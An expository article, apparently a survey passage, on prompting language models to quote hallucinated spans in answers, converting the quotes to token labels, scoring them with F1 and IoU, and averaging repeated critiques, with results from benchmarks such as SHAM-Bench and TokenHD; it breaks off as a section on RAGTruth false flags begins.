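# Language models as critics of hallucinated text: marking unsupported spans and averaging repeated critiques

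## Hallucinated spans, critics and repeated critiques

A language model hallucinates when it writes fluent text that is false or unsupported by its source material. Much of the work on this problem is about identifying which parts of a finished answer can be trusted. One method is to ask a second language model to quote the false or unsupported parts. The quotes often change when the same request runs again, so averaging many runs word by word might give better labels than a single run.

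Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a short note about an invented lighthouse at Aldport. According to the note, the lighthouse opened in 1871, its tower is 30 metres high, and it has worked automatically since 1984. The model writes: "The Aldport lighthouse opened in 1871. It stands 30 metres tall, runs on electric light and went automatic in 1984." The note contains nothing about the lamp. A checker who gives one verdict on the whole answer can report only that it contains a hallucination somewhere. A checker who judges each sentence would accept the first and reject the second, including its ten supported words. A checker who works with spans, meaning continuous stretches of text inside the answer, marks only the four unsupported words, "runs on electric light".

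Sentences that are only partly wrong are common. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages. Annotators judged 27.0% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 39.9% wholly wrong and 33.1% a mixture. These proportions will have shifted, since GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, but a single verdict on a mixed sentence is always either too harsh or too lenient.

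To score these marks or train on them, researchers turn them into labels on tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. Each token that overlaps a marked span gets a 1 and every other token gets a 0. These are called hard labels. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a benchmark built from human-annotated datasets, uses this rule. It also converts the marks into sentence labels, counting a sentence as hallucinated if any marked span touches it. Sentence labels can't be converted back into spans, because they don't show which words were marked.

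Here, a critic is a language model prompted to find and quote the hallucinated spans in a given answer. Its output from one run is called a critique.

### Three senses of "hallucination"

What a critic should look for depends on what the word means, and researchers use it in at least three ways.

In the oldest use of "hallucination", an answer is judged against a supplied source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace this use to machine translation, where the term meant output unrelated to the input. In summarization it came to cover any span that the document does not support, even a true one. Researchers also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source ("opened in 1781"), from extrinsic ones, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source (the electric light).

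As models grew more capable, people also began to use "hallucination" for statements that are false about the world, whether or not the model had been given a source document. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, call these open-domain hallucinations, and use "closed-domain" for those tied to a given source.

An answer can easily be a hallucination in one of these two senses and not the other. If the Aldport lamp really is electric, "runs on electric light" is a hallucination relative to the note but true of the lighthouse. If the note has the wrong opening year, an answer that repeats it is faithful but false. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarization may call that a hallucination, while someone who tests factual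 knowledge may not. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should specify what it takes as the truth, how much of that the model could see, and which source takes priority when two conflict.

In the third sense, used for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, a hallucination is a wrong step. An example is "The lighthouse opened in 1871, so it stands 30 metres tall." Both facts are in the note and may be true of the lighthouse, but the "so" is an error because the height doesn't follow from the opening date.

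Papers disagree about whether a bad step counts as a hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, reserves the term for unsupported real-world facts and treats any other incorrect output as an error, which would exclude the faulty "so". Liu and colleagues count false claims about the reference world as hallucinations, but not poor plans built on correct beliefs. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, includes contradictions and flawed reasoning within an answer. Averaging works the same under any of these definitions, but accuracy figures depend on which one is used, because a critic that is good at comparing text with a document may be poor at checking algebra.

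### Scoring the flagged words

Suppose a critic reads the Aldport answer and quotes "on electric light and went automatic". It has caught three of the four unsupported words and swept in three supported ones. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated; with whole words as tokens, that is 3 out of 6, or 0.5. Recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the critic flagged, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

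$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 + 0.75} = 0.6$$

Some studies instead report intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Here that is 3 out of 7, or about 0.43. For a single answer, IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), so either measure can be computed from the other. IoU is lower whenever the overlap is partial.

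Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens labelled correctly, can be high even for a critic that finds no errors. The critic above labelled 16 of the 20 words correctly, or 80%, but a critic that flags nothing would score the same. The problem grows as hallucinated words become rarer. Huang and Lane give the average share of hallucinated words for each task in their benchmark of 6,461 answers, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the accuracy of a critic that flags nothing.

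| Task | Hallucinated words | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text from structured data | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| Question answering with a supplied context | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| Machine translation | 13.6% | 86.4% |
| Question answering without a context | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| Biographies | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Summarization | 29.4% | 70.6% |

RAGTruth is a dataset of answers by large language models. The summarization figure mixes its summaries, in which 3.0% of words are hallucinated, with much older machine summaries, in which 46.6% are. The older summaries average about 20 words each and make up more than half of the set. The figure is an average over answers, so each of these short summaries counts as much as one six times as long. Across all the words in the summarization set, the hallucinated share is nearer 15%.

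F1 correctly gives zero to a critic that flags nothing, but it still varies with the base rate of hallucinated words. A critic that flags every word has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of hallucinated words. Its F1 is about 0.08 on an answer with 4% hallucinated words and 0.45 on one with 29%. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tested a similar baseline on a shared test set of answers in many languages. Marking every character as hallucinated scored an average IoU of 37.5% across ten of the languages. In Chinese it scored 47.7%, beating GPT-4o-mini, which scored 39.9% when asked directly for the hallucinated spans. An F1 or IoU score therefore means little without the dataset's base rate.

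When an answer contains no hallucination and the critic flags nothing, the overlap formulas divide zero by zero. Wastl and colleagues set IoU to 1 in that case, so one wrongly flagged word lowers the score from 1 to 0. Scores for short spans are also very sensitive to where a quote begins or ends. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), who count overlap in characters in *SOPO*, warn that a one-token deviation can drop F1 from 1.0 to 0.2 when the true span is only a few words long. A critic that finds the same error twice but starts or ends the quote in a different place can therefore look much less consistent than it is.

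### Resampling answers and repeating critiques

Repetition enters hallucination detection in two different places, and the resulting scores look alike.

SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues, puts the same question to the model several more times and looks for disagreement among the answers, on the theory that facts the model has learned will recur while invented details will vary. In one version, a language model receives a sentence from the original answer together with one of the new answers, and judges whether the new answer supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average over all the new answers. If the Aldport model wrote five more summaries and only one supported the sentence with the electric light, it would score 0.8.

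The approach is still in use. *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a variant in which a classifier estimates how likely each new answer is to contradict each sentence of the original answer. It averages those probabilities over the new answers and uses the highest sentence average as the score for the whole original answer. *HalluScan* (2026) generates five answers, breaks them into separate claims and measures agreement between pairs of answers as the intersection over union of their claims.

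Other versions work on single tokens, where they are most easily confused with repeated critiques. Wastl and colleagues align each token of the original answer with a token in each alternative answer, then take the median similarity. Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, generates three answers, records the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token, and flags tokens at positions where the variance exceeds 0.5. This method labels every token using repeated runs, but each run produces a new answer instead of a critique of the same one. The answers may also have different words at the same position, so high variance can reflect a change of wording as well as doubt about a fact.

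The other kind of repetition leaves the answer alone and repeats the judgement. ChainPoll is an early example. Friel and Sanyal ask GPT-3.5 Turbo whether a given answer contains hallucinations, have it reason in writing first, and run the request about five times. The score is the share of runs that end in "yes". On four datasets this reached an average AUROC of 0.781, against 0.673 for the better of two SelfCheckGPT variants. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

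That gap is weak evidence that repeated judging beats resampling in general. Friel and Sanyal work for Galileo, which offers ChainPoll in its product, and their comparison left out the SelfCheckGPT variant that prompts a language model. They also put considerable effort into wording their own prompt, so the main comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the prompt and how much from asking five times.

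Disagreement between new answers reflects the answering model's uncertainty, while disagreement between critiques of one fixed answer reflects the critic's. Resampling therefore misses a falsehood that the model produces every time. Wastl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and try to repair it by drawing the alternative answers from a stronger model. A critic with the source can still catch such a falsehood, and it can also clear a true but minor detail that the answering model mentions in only one summary out of five. Resampling also requires the answering model or a stand-in for it, while a critic needs only the question, the answer and the source, if there is one.

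Wastl and colleagues tested both approaches on the same answers, though with a single critique each. Prompting GPT-4o-mini directly for hallucinated spans gave an average IoU of 50.4% across the ten languages. Comparing the answers with new samples from the original models gave 40.9%, and comparing them with alternative answers from GPT-4o-mini gave 46.9%. In Finnish and French, however, comparison with GPT-4o-mini's answers worked clearly better than asking it for the spans, perhaps because it could produce the right answer but could not locate the error in another model's.

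ChainPoll gives one score for the whole answer. If each critique quotes the spans it flags, each token can instead be scored by the share of critiques that flagged it. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure in a framework called TokenHD. Its main aim was to train detectors, small models that output a hallucination score for every token without writing a critique. Training them took tens of thousands of labelled solutions to mathematical problems, too many to annotate affordably with the strongest models. Min and colleagues therefore used cheaper critics, ran each one several times on the same solution and averaged the hard labels to reduce the variance of a single critique. They use "hallucination" to include wrong calculations and invalid inferences as well as unsupported factual claims. They report F1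 on solutions that contain errors and the share of tokens left unflagged on solutions that don't. The reference labels for this evaluation come from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3.

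## Prompting a critic and turning its quotes into token labels

A critic's flags depend partly on the wording of its prompt, and its quotes must match exact positions in the answer before they can be averaged. Min and colleagues publish their prompts and matching method for TokenHD. They use the same prompts for the critics that label training data and for the labeler models, which supply the reference labels.

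### The TokenHD prompt

For mathematics and science questions, the critic receives a problem and a proposed solution, but no correct answer. Min and colleagues print the prompt without commentary, though other studies document several of the failures it seems designed to prevent.

The critic must first go through the solution step by step, looking for errors of reasoning, logic, fact and calculation, and for a wrong final answer. Otherwise it could judge the solution by its fluent style or its final answer, which can be correct when two mistakes cancel out. Liu and Chen (2025), in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, go further and have the critic write its own answer to the question before it checks the given one.

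Min and colleagues tell the critic twice to extract every error and warn it not to stop after the first. One error is enough to show that a solution is wrong, but token labels require finding them all, because the tokens in any error the critic misses are labeled 0, just like correct text.

Quotes must reproduce the faulty text exactly, including its punctuation and mathematical notation, but language models are unreliable at this. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, note that models tend to fix typos, change capital letters and even correct false statements as they copy. Correcting false statements is especially awkward for a critic. If the Aldport summary said the lighthouse opened in 1781 and the critic quoted the corrected "opened in 1871", the critic would have found the error but quoted words that the summary doesn't contain.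 Even a small change can make a search for the quote fail, as happened in one of Semin and colleagues' examples when a model dropped the spaces from "Saint - Gaudens".

Each quote must also be complete and relevant to its error, and the critic may not quote a symbol or formula on its own. A reader would learn little from a bare "x", and a program searching for it might find it in every line.

The critic puts each quote between its own pair of numbered tags, so a program can separate the quotes even when they contain commas or line breaks. It quotes the errors instead of giving their start and end character positions because language models count characters badly. When Semin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini find the names of people, places and organisations, it scored an F1 of 38.3% using character positions and 79.0% using quotes.

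A third option is to have the critic rewrite the whole answer with marks around the errors. Liu and Chen found that this also worked better than character numbers. With Llama 3.1 8B, IoU on English answers rose from 33.7% to 40.0%. The marks show exactly where each error is, but the critic has to reproduce the entire answer, which usually takes more output tokens and gives it more chances to miscopy.

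Finally, a critic that finds no errors must reply "No errors!", and every token then gets a 0. Without this option, a critic told to list errors might list some anyway. This sometimes happens even when the critic is allowed to return nothing. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that models, typically GPT-4o, would flag a correct statement and then explain that it agreed with the data. A fixed phrase also helps a program distinguish a reply that reports no errors from one that was cut off.

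### Prompts for code and for supplied sources

For code, Min and colleagues keep this structure but specify what counts as an error, including syntax errors, wrong algorithms, unhandled edge cases such as an empty input, exceeded time or memory limits, and contradictions between the code and its explanation. The critic also has to check that library functions do what the solution assumes. The copying rule also covers indentation, which affects how code runs in some programming languages.

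The code prompt is more flexible about quote length. The critic may quote a single symbol if that is the whole error, such as a "<" that should be "<=", or a whole block of lines if one logical error spans them.

Answers based on source passages need a different prompt. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) reproduce one from the RAGTruth project and use it to train a Llama model. The model looks for conflicts, where the answer contradicts the passages, and for baseless information, which the passages neither state nor imply. These correspond roughly to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. The model returns a JSON list of spans, or an empty list if it finds none.

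This prompt has no instruction to work step by step, copy exactly or keep the spans short. The omission matters less for Yamada and Arase's model, which could learn such conventions from about 8,000 human-annotated answers, than for a critic that has only the prompt and would have to guess them.

The critic would also have to guess how far an answer may go beyond the passages. *RAGTruth* (2024) distinguishes evident conflicts, such as a wrong number, from subtle ones, where a change of wording alters the meaning or severity of a statement. The prompt makes no such distinction, and even careful annotators can disagree about the subtle cases. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a refined annotation of RAGTruth with 3,540 additional spans. Some correct plain oversights, such as an answer that gave "100 passengers and 5 crew"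 when the source listed 100 sick people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew. But 39% of the new spans were unsupported generalisations and another 18% were inferences stated as fact, and two critics given the same definition could easily disagree about these.

### Choices that change the flags

Giving the critic evidence can make its quotes much more accurate. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as a critic on Mu-SHROOM, the multilingual shared task that Wastl and colleagues also entered. On the English test set, its quotes reached an IoU of 44% when it had only the question and the answer, and 56% when it also had material from a web search for the question. Longer evidence can lower the score, however. Liu and Chen gave their critic a summary of a relevant Wikipedia article, and IoU with Qwen2.5 14B fell from 42.6% to 38.2% when they replaced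 the summary with the full extract.

If there is no evidence, the prompt has to define "unsupported" in some other way. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) tell the critic to flag any fact that the question does not support. Taken literally, this would flag most correct answers. For example, the question "When did the lighthouse open?" does not support the answer "1871", even if that is the right year. Their system still ranked first in Arabic and Basque, so the models probably relied on their own knowledge instead of applying the definition strictly.

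The size of a span is also a matter of convention. In an example from Liu and Chen, an answer says that the swimmer Petra van Staveren won a silver medal, when she won gold. One annotator might mark "silver" and another "a silver medal". Both found the error, but the F1 between their marks is only 0.5.

Hikal and colleagues ask for the smallest span whose removal would eliminate the hallucination, which here is "silver". Min and colleagues use a similar rubric for human annotators, who mark the smallest continuous span that contains the error. If the error is a single symbol or value, they mark the smallest clause or equation that makes sense of it. *Enoki* (2026) reports that human annotators often mark a whole phrase around the error, so a critic that marks only the exact word can score lower against human labels.

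Errors that follow from earlier errors are harder to label. Suppose a solution says, "12 × 7 = 74. Adding 6 gives 80, so the answer is 80." The multiplication should give 84. The addition is correct given 74, but the final answer is wrong.

Min and colleagues' rubric counts wrong operations, invalid inferences, unsupported facts and wrong intermediate conclusions as errors, but it gives conflicting guidance on errors caused by earlier ones. Under one criterion, annotators mark both an error and any later error it causes. Under another, they mark a later step only if it adds a new, independent error. If "12 × 7 = 74" leads to a wrong final answer, annotators would mark both under the first criterion but only the multiplication under the second. They are supposed to apply the criteria in order and use the later ones for ambiguous cases, which may favour marking only the multiplication.

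The critics' prompt does not include the rubric, and it lists wrong final answers among the errors to extract, so a critic may well quote the 80 too. Two critiques can therefore identify the same mistake but flag different tokens.

The rubric is clearer that annotators should not mark redundant but valid steps, differences of style, or equivalent ways of writing a correct expression.

Strictness is harder to control, because telling a model to flag less can make it flag more. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked models to find errors in 496 short hotel advertisements, using the hotels' descriptions as the source. Two sets of human annotations contained 320 and 315 errors. GPT-4o marked 556, often with nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few. Some leniency made sense, because promotional phrases such as "a local gem" were acceptable in these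 texts. But when the researchers prompted the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct advertisement, the models marked more errors.

They give no counts for this comparison and describe the two changes together, so either could be responsible. The correct example may have set a standard that other advertisements failed to meet.

Similarly, Liu and Chen's critic kept flagging typos, which the human annotators rarely counted as hallucinations. Liu and Chen told it to ignore spelling and grammar, but with Llama 3.1 8B, IoU fell from 40.0% to 29.1%. They suspect the model could not separate typos from hallucinations because it treated both simply as errors.

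Removing a category from the prompt may work better than telling the critic to ignore it. In *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had GPT models mark translation errors under headings such as accuracy, omission and style. GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of the errors it marked under a heading for local conventions, which covered things like dates and currencies. One of these was the word "Euros" in a correct translation from Czech. When Kocmi and Federmann deleted the heading, about half of those errors moved to other headings and the rest disappeared. The metric then ranked translation systems better for Czech and German but slightly worse across 15 languages. A later version, GEMBA-MQM V2, prompts for error descriptions because marking spans is hard for generative models.

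Detailed guidelines can also reduce over-flagging. Kasner and colleagues tried several prompts on the same 84 texts, which models had written from structured data such as weather forecasts.

| Prompt | Flags per text, Llama 3.3 | Flags per text, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full guidelines | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Full guidelines and five examples | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Full guidelines and an instruction to reason first | 0.8 | 1.1 |
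| No detailed guidelines | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The number of flags Llama 3.3 produced varied about fourfold across prompts. Instructing it to reason first more than halved its F1, because its reasoning led it to leave real errors unmarked. The same instruction barely changed the results for DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons before answering. Kasner and colleagues ran both models with a fixed random seed and no random sampling, so these differences come from the prompts, not chance variation between runs.

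### From quotes to token labels

Once the critic has replied, Min and colleagues convert its quotes into labels in five steps.

1. A program extracts the quotes from the numbered tags.
2. A second model, o4-mini, receives the quotes together with the original solution. For each quote it looks for the most similar passage and returns the exact original wording, without adding or removing content. If it finds no reasonable match, it reports that.
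3. The program checks whether each returned passage occurs character for character in the solution, and keeps those that do.
4. Passages that fail the check go back to o4-mini, for up to three rounds in total.
5. The program turns the restored quotes into hard labels, with a 1 for every token they overlap.

If a critic misquoted "runs on electric light" from the Aldport summary as "runs on electric lighting", a plain search would find nothing. The second model should return the original wording, and those four words would then get a 1. Any token that overlaps the quote by at least one character is marked in full, even if the quote ends in the middle of it.

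Min and colleagues report how many quotes matched the solution before and after restoration.

| Critic | Quotes matching before | Quotes matching after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 26.57% | 96.43% | 69.86 |
| QwQ-32B | 44.18% | 97.46% | 53.28 |
| o4-mini | 83.19% | 98.74% | 15.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.66% | 99.45% | 3.79 |
| Average as reported | 64.25% | 98.10% | 33.85 |

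The reported averages differ slightly from the plain means of the four rows (62.40% and 98.02%), perhaps because some critics produced more quotes than others. Restoration matters most for the weaker critics. Without it, nearly three-quarters of the quotes from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B would have produced no labels. Restoration also shrinks the gap between the best and worst critic from 69 percentage points to 3. Most mismatches were small, typically in the formatting of formulas or in paragraph breaks.

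These rates do not measure whether the labels are in the right place. The program checks only that the restored text occurs somewhere in the solution, so o4-mini could return a real passage other than the one the critic was quoting. The published algorithm also gives o4-mini its failed attempt in the next round instead of the critic's original words, so a bad first guess could lead it further from the right passage.

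There are cheaper ways to handle small copying errors. Hikal and colleagues accept two spans as a match if their similarity is at least 0.9:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character edits}}{\text{length of the longer span}}$$

They describe comparing quotes with the reference annotations, which don't exist for new text, but the same test could compare a quote with passages of the answer. "It stands 30 meters tall" differs from "It stands 30 metres tall" by two edits in 24 characters, which gives a similarity of about 0.92, a match. The rule is much stricter for short quotes, since a single wrong character rules out a match when both spans have fewer than ten characters.

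Semin and colleagues prevent miscopying by restricting the critic, while it writes a quote, to text that continues a passage of the answer. Every quote therefore appears in the answer, though the critic can still choose the wrong passage. The method requires access to the model's probabilities for each next token, so they could not use it with GPT-5-mini.

Huang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no quotes. They had OpenAI's o1 correct the answer with as few changes as possible, then flagged every word it deleted or replaced. This method reached an IoU of 53% on English, close to the 56% from quotes, but used a more expensive model.

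### Where alignment fails

Suppose an answer reads: "The lighthouse opened in 1871. The keeper's cottage opened in 1871." According to the source, the cottage opened in 1890. The critic correctly marks the second sentence as unsupported and quotes "opened in 1871", which occurs twice. The restoration algorithm returns text without a position, so the program needs another rule to choose an occurrence. Marking the first would flag the correct date and miss the error. Marking both would catch the error but also flag the correct date. Repeating the critique would not help if the critic gave the same quote each time.

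One remedy is to ask the critic which occurrence it means. Semin and colleagues tested this on strings of about 100 random words, where the model had to pick out some occurrences of a pattern and leave others. Adding an occurrence number raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 48.4% to 76.4%. But this method depends on the model's ability to count, and it brought little benefit on ordinary texts, where most spans occur only once. The critic could also quote more context, such as "cottage opened in 1871", but then the label would also cover a correct word.

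Omissions are a different problem because there is nothing to quote. A solution might divide by a variable without ruling out zero, or a program might lack a check for an empty list. Min and colleagues' code prompt counts unhandled edge cases as errors but allows only quotes from the existing text. The critic therefore has to choose a nearby line, and it may choose a different one on another run. Kasner and colleagues conclude that span annotation is poorly suited to omissions and recommend combining it with other methods.

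Semin and colleagues handle missing words in grammar correction by having the model quote the word just before the gap. Their program then records a zero-length span at that point. This works for their scoring, but a zero-length span overlaps no token, so the omission would get no label under Min and colleagues' rule.

An error can also be a contradiction between two distant sentences. An answer might call the lighthouse the oldest on its coast and, several paragraphs later, say that it opened after its neighbour. If no source settles the matter, either sentence could be false. The critic might quote the first, the second, both, or the whole passage from one to the other. Under Min and colleagues' rubric, annotators should not merge separate errors across correct text, but a contradiction like this is a single error involving two separate sentences.

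Two separate quotes would mark both sentences, but the labels would no longer show that the sentences belong together. If the critic joined the sentences with an ellipsis, the combined quote would not appear in the answer, and o4-mini would have to drop one sentence or include all the text between them. If half the critiques quoted one sentence and half the other, each sentence would get an average score of 0.5, even though every critique had found the contradiction.

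When restoration fails, the tokens in the lost quote get a 0, as if the critic had found nothing wrong with them. Suppose a critic quotes the same error in every run, but only 26.57% of its quotes match, as with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B before restoration. Those tokens would average about 0.27, and a threshold of 0.5 would class them as correct. At the restored rate of 96.43%, they would average about 0.96.

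This calculation assumes that every quote is equally likely to get lost. Errors inside formulas are probably lost more often, because critics often miscopy formulas. Min and colleagues discard solutions that have a wrong final answer but no flagged tokens, which removes some of the cases where every quote went missing. This filter would not catch a solution that lost one quote out of three. A program could avoid confusing a lost quote with the absence of a flagged error by recording unmatched quotes as missing data instead of zeros.

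## How accurate a single critique is

A critic can quote the answer exactly and still flag correct text or miss other errors. Researchers measure both kinds of mistake by comparing the critic's labels with reference labels from human annotators or stronger models. The critics in these comparisons date from 2024 to early 2026, so the best current models may do better.

### Results on six tasks

Huang and Lane compared critics' error marking with human labels on the six tasks of SHAM-Bench. Each critic received a question, an answer and some evidence, and had to quote the shortest spans that captured the errors. Huang and Lane calculated F1 for each answer, averaged the scores within each task, and then averaged the six task scores. GPT-5-mini (August 2025) scored 0.498 when it reasoned before replying and 0.425 when it did not.

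Reasoning also helped smaller models. Qwen3-4B, from April 2025, rose from 0.298 to 0.442. Olmo 3 7B, from November 2025, scored 0.383 in its ordinary version and 0.425 in the version trained to reason. But Llama 3.3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, did worse when Kasner and colleagues told it to reason first.

Much of Qwen3-4B's gain from reasoning was due to fewer false flags. Any flag on a clean answer lowers the score from 1 to 0. Without reasoning, the model averaged 0.13 on clean answers, so it flagged something in about 87% of them. With reasoning it averaged 0.67, so it still raised a false alarm in about a third. The ordinary version of Olmo 3 instead flagged too little, so it averaged only 0.28 on answers with hallucinations, compared with 0.39 for the reasoning version.

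The credit for clean answers inflates the averages on tasks where many answers are clean. LettuceDetect, a small detector trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.695 on RAGTruth's summaries in SHAM-Bench, but Dong and colleagues report an F1 of 44.6% for the same detector on the same summaries. They appear to pool all the answers' text before calculating F1, so a clean answer can lower the score through false flags but can't raise it.

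Huang and Lane also compared the prompted critics with models that other researchers had trained to find hallucinations. The strongest was a version of Llama 2 13B trained on about 18,000 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth.

| Task | GPT-5-mini with reasoning | Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | LettuceDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with a supplied context | 0.603 | 0.865 | 0.833 |
| Writing text from structured data | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.614 |
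| Summarization | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.541 |
| Question answering without a context | 0.402 | 0.367 | 0.324 |
| Biographies | 0.525 | 0.354 | 0.198 |
| Machine translation | 0.435 | 0.398 | 0.382 |
| Average | 0.498 | 0.518 | 0.482 |

The trained Llama model has the highest average, but RAGTruth supplies all the test answers for the first two tasks and a quarter of the summaries. On the three tasks with no RAGTruth answers, the Llama model averages 0.373, below GPT-5-mini's 0.454. Even within summarization, the Llama model's F1 falls from 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries to 0.323 on FaithBench, another set of summaries by modern models.

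Training data can also make a detector flag too much. Of the answers used to train a detector called PsiloQA, 96% contained hallucinations. PsiloQA scored 0.547 on the old machine summaries, most of which contain hallucinations, but only 0.053 on RAGTruth's summaries. A prompted critic avoids this particular problem because it hasn't learned one dataset's proportion of errors.

The scores for biographies and for questions without a context are harder to interpret. GPT-5 retrieved the evidence for these tasks after human annotators had labelled the answers. A critic could therefore flag a true statement just because GPT-5 had not retrieved any support for it.

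### Boundary disagreements and doubtful labels

An F1 of about 0.5 could mean that a critic misses many errors, or that it finds most of them but quotes too much or too little text. To distinguish these possibilities, Huang and Lane counted how many human-marked spans overlapped at least one of GPT-5-mini's quotes, and found that 7,542 of 10,066 (74.9%) did. Among the overlapping pairs, quotes that were too long averaged 23 words more than the human span, and quotes that were too short averaged 31 words fewer.

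Overlap is a lenient test, since a critic that flagged every word would always pass. Still, the large differences in span length suggest that mismatched span boundaries account for much of the lost F1.

The effect was severe in one of Huang and Lane's examples, a translated patent, where only 1 in 24 of the tokens that GPT-5-mini flagged matched the human marks, giving an F1 of 0.08. The translation describes an "attached plug" with "uphill slopes", where the reference translation has an "attachment socket" with "lift-off ramps". A strict reader could defend flagging many words that the human annotators accepted.

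Huang and Lane then had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 human-marked spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely. It classified 64% as labelling errors by the human annotators. Another 14% were overgeneralisations, in which the answer made a broader or stronger claim than the source, and 11% were unsupported details, such as calling a restaurant's atmosphere "casual" when the data had no entry for atmosphere. The rest were mostly facts attributed to the wrong source or entity, and subjective wording such as "cozy".

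If GPT-5.4's classifications were correct, GPT-5-mini completely missed only about 900 real hallucinations, or 9% of all the marked spans. This estimate is probably too favourable, because Huang and Lane did not check the classifications by hand, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as the critic, so the two models may make similar mistakes. The "labelling error" category was also broad, covering not only duplicate marks and stray fragments but also modest inferences that a stricter annotator could reasonably mark.

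The analysis covers only the missed spans. It doesn't show how many of the spans that GPT-5-mini found were also labelling errors, or how many of its apparent false flags were real hallucinations that the annotators overlooked.

### Missed errors in mathematics

In TokenHD, Min and colleagues tested four critics on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini is a model from 2024, and the critics came out between March and May 2025. These are the critics' results on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

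| Critic | F1 on flawed solutions | Tokens left unflagged in correct solutions | Recall minus false-flag rate in flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 71.39% | 99.93% | 69.8 points |
| QwQ-32B | 55.05% | 99.78% | 47.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.60% | 98.56% | 40.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 43.95% | 99.80% | 37.0 points |

These critics miss errors far more often than they flag anything in a correct solution. The same is true on the other three mathematics benchmarks, where F1 on flawed solutions ranges from 34.51% to 76.09% and every critic leaves at least 96.99% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged.

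F1 can't show how much a critic lost by missing errors and how much by flagging correct text next to them. The last column of the table gives some indication. It comes from the AUROC that Min and colleagues report for flawed solutions, which compares hallucinated tokens with correct ones and counts ties as half. Since each token has a hard label, a hallucinated token scores higher than a correct one only if the critic flagged it and left the correct one alone. Writing *R* for recall and *F* for the share of correct tokens that the critic flags:

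$$\text{AUROC} = R(1-F) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[RF + (1-R)(1-F)\right] = \frac{1 + R - F}{2}$$

GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.704, so its recall was about 41 percentage points above its false-flag rate. If it flagged correct tokens as rarely in flawed solutions as in correct solutions, it found about 42% of the hallucinated tokens. If it flagged 10% of the correct tokens, it found about 51%. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives a recall of at least 70%.

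The near-perfect scores on correct solutions are less impressive than they look, because a critic that flags nothing would get 100%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, left 98.94% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged, but its F1 on flawed solutions was only 9.86%. The score is also a percentage of tokens, so it can be high even when many solutions contain a false alarm. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 1.44% of the tokens. If each false alarm covered about 5% of a solution, GPT-4.1 would have reported a nonexistent error in more than a quarter of the correct solutions.

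The correct solutions were also relatively easy cases, because Min and colleagues included a solution in this group only if it reached the right answer and the labeler models found no errors in it.

Min and colleagues do not state how many critiques they used to compute each critic's F1. Their AUROC calculation uses only 0s and 1s, as a single critique would produce. If they averaged several critiques before applying a threshold, the figures may differ from those of a typical single critique.

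GPT-5 and o3 scored 86.68% and 82.03% on flawed Math-500 solutions, but the reference labels come from their own annotations, so these scores partly measure each model's agreement with itself. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are also OpenAI models, which might raise their agreement with the reference labels too.

Min and colleagues averaged the two labelers' scores and counted a token as hallucinated if the average was above 0.5. If only one labeler ever flags a token, the token's average can't exceed 0.5. The evaluation therefore treats a critic's correct quote of an error as a false flag if GPT-5 always finds the error and o3 always misses it.

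Human raters gave a sample of the reference labels 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. They reviewed existing marks, with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead of marking the solutions from scratch. This is a reasonable way to catch bad marks, but people who start from a finished annotation may overlook the same errors the labelers did.

### False flags on source documents

On RAGTruth, where the critic compares an answer with source material, several strong models make the opposite mistake. Dong and colleagues measured character-level precision and recall against the human labels.

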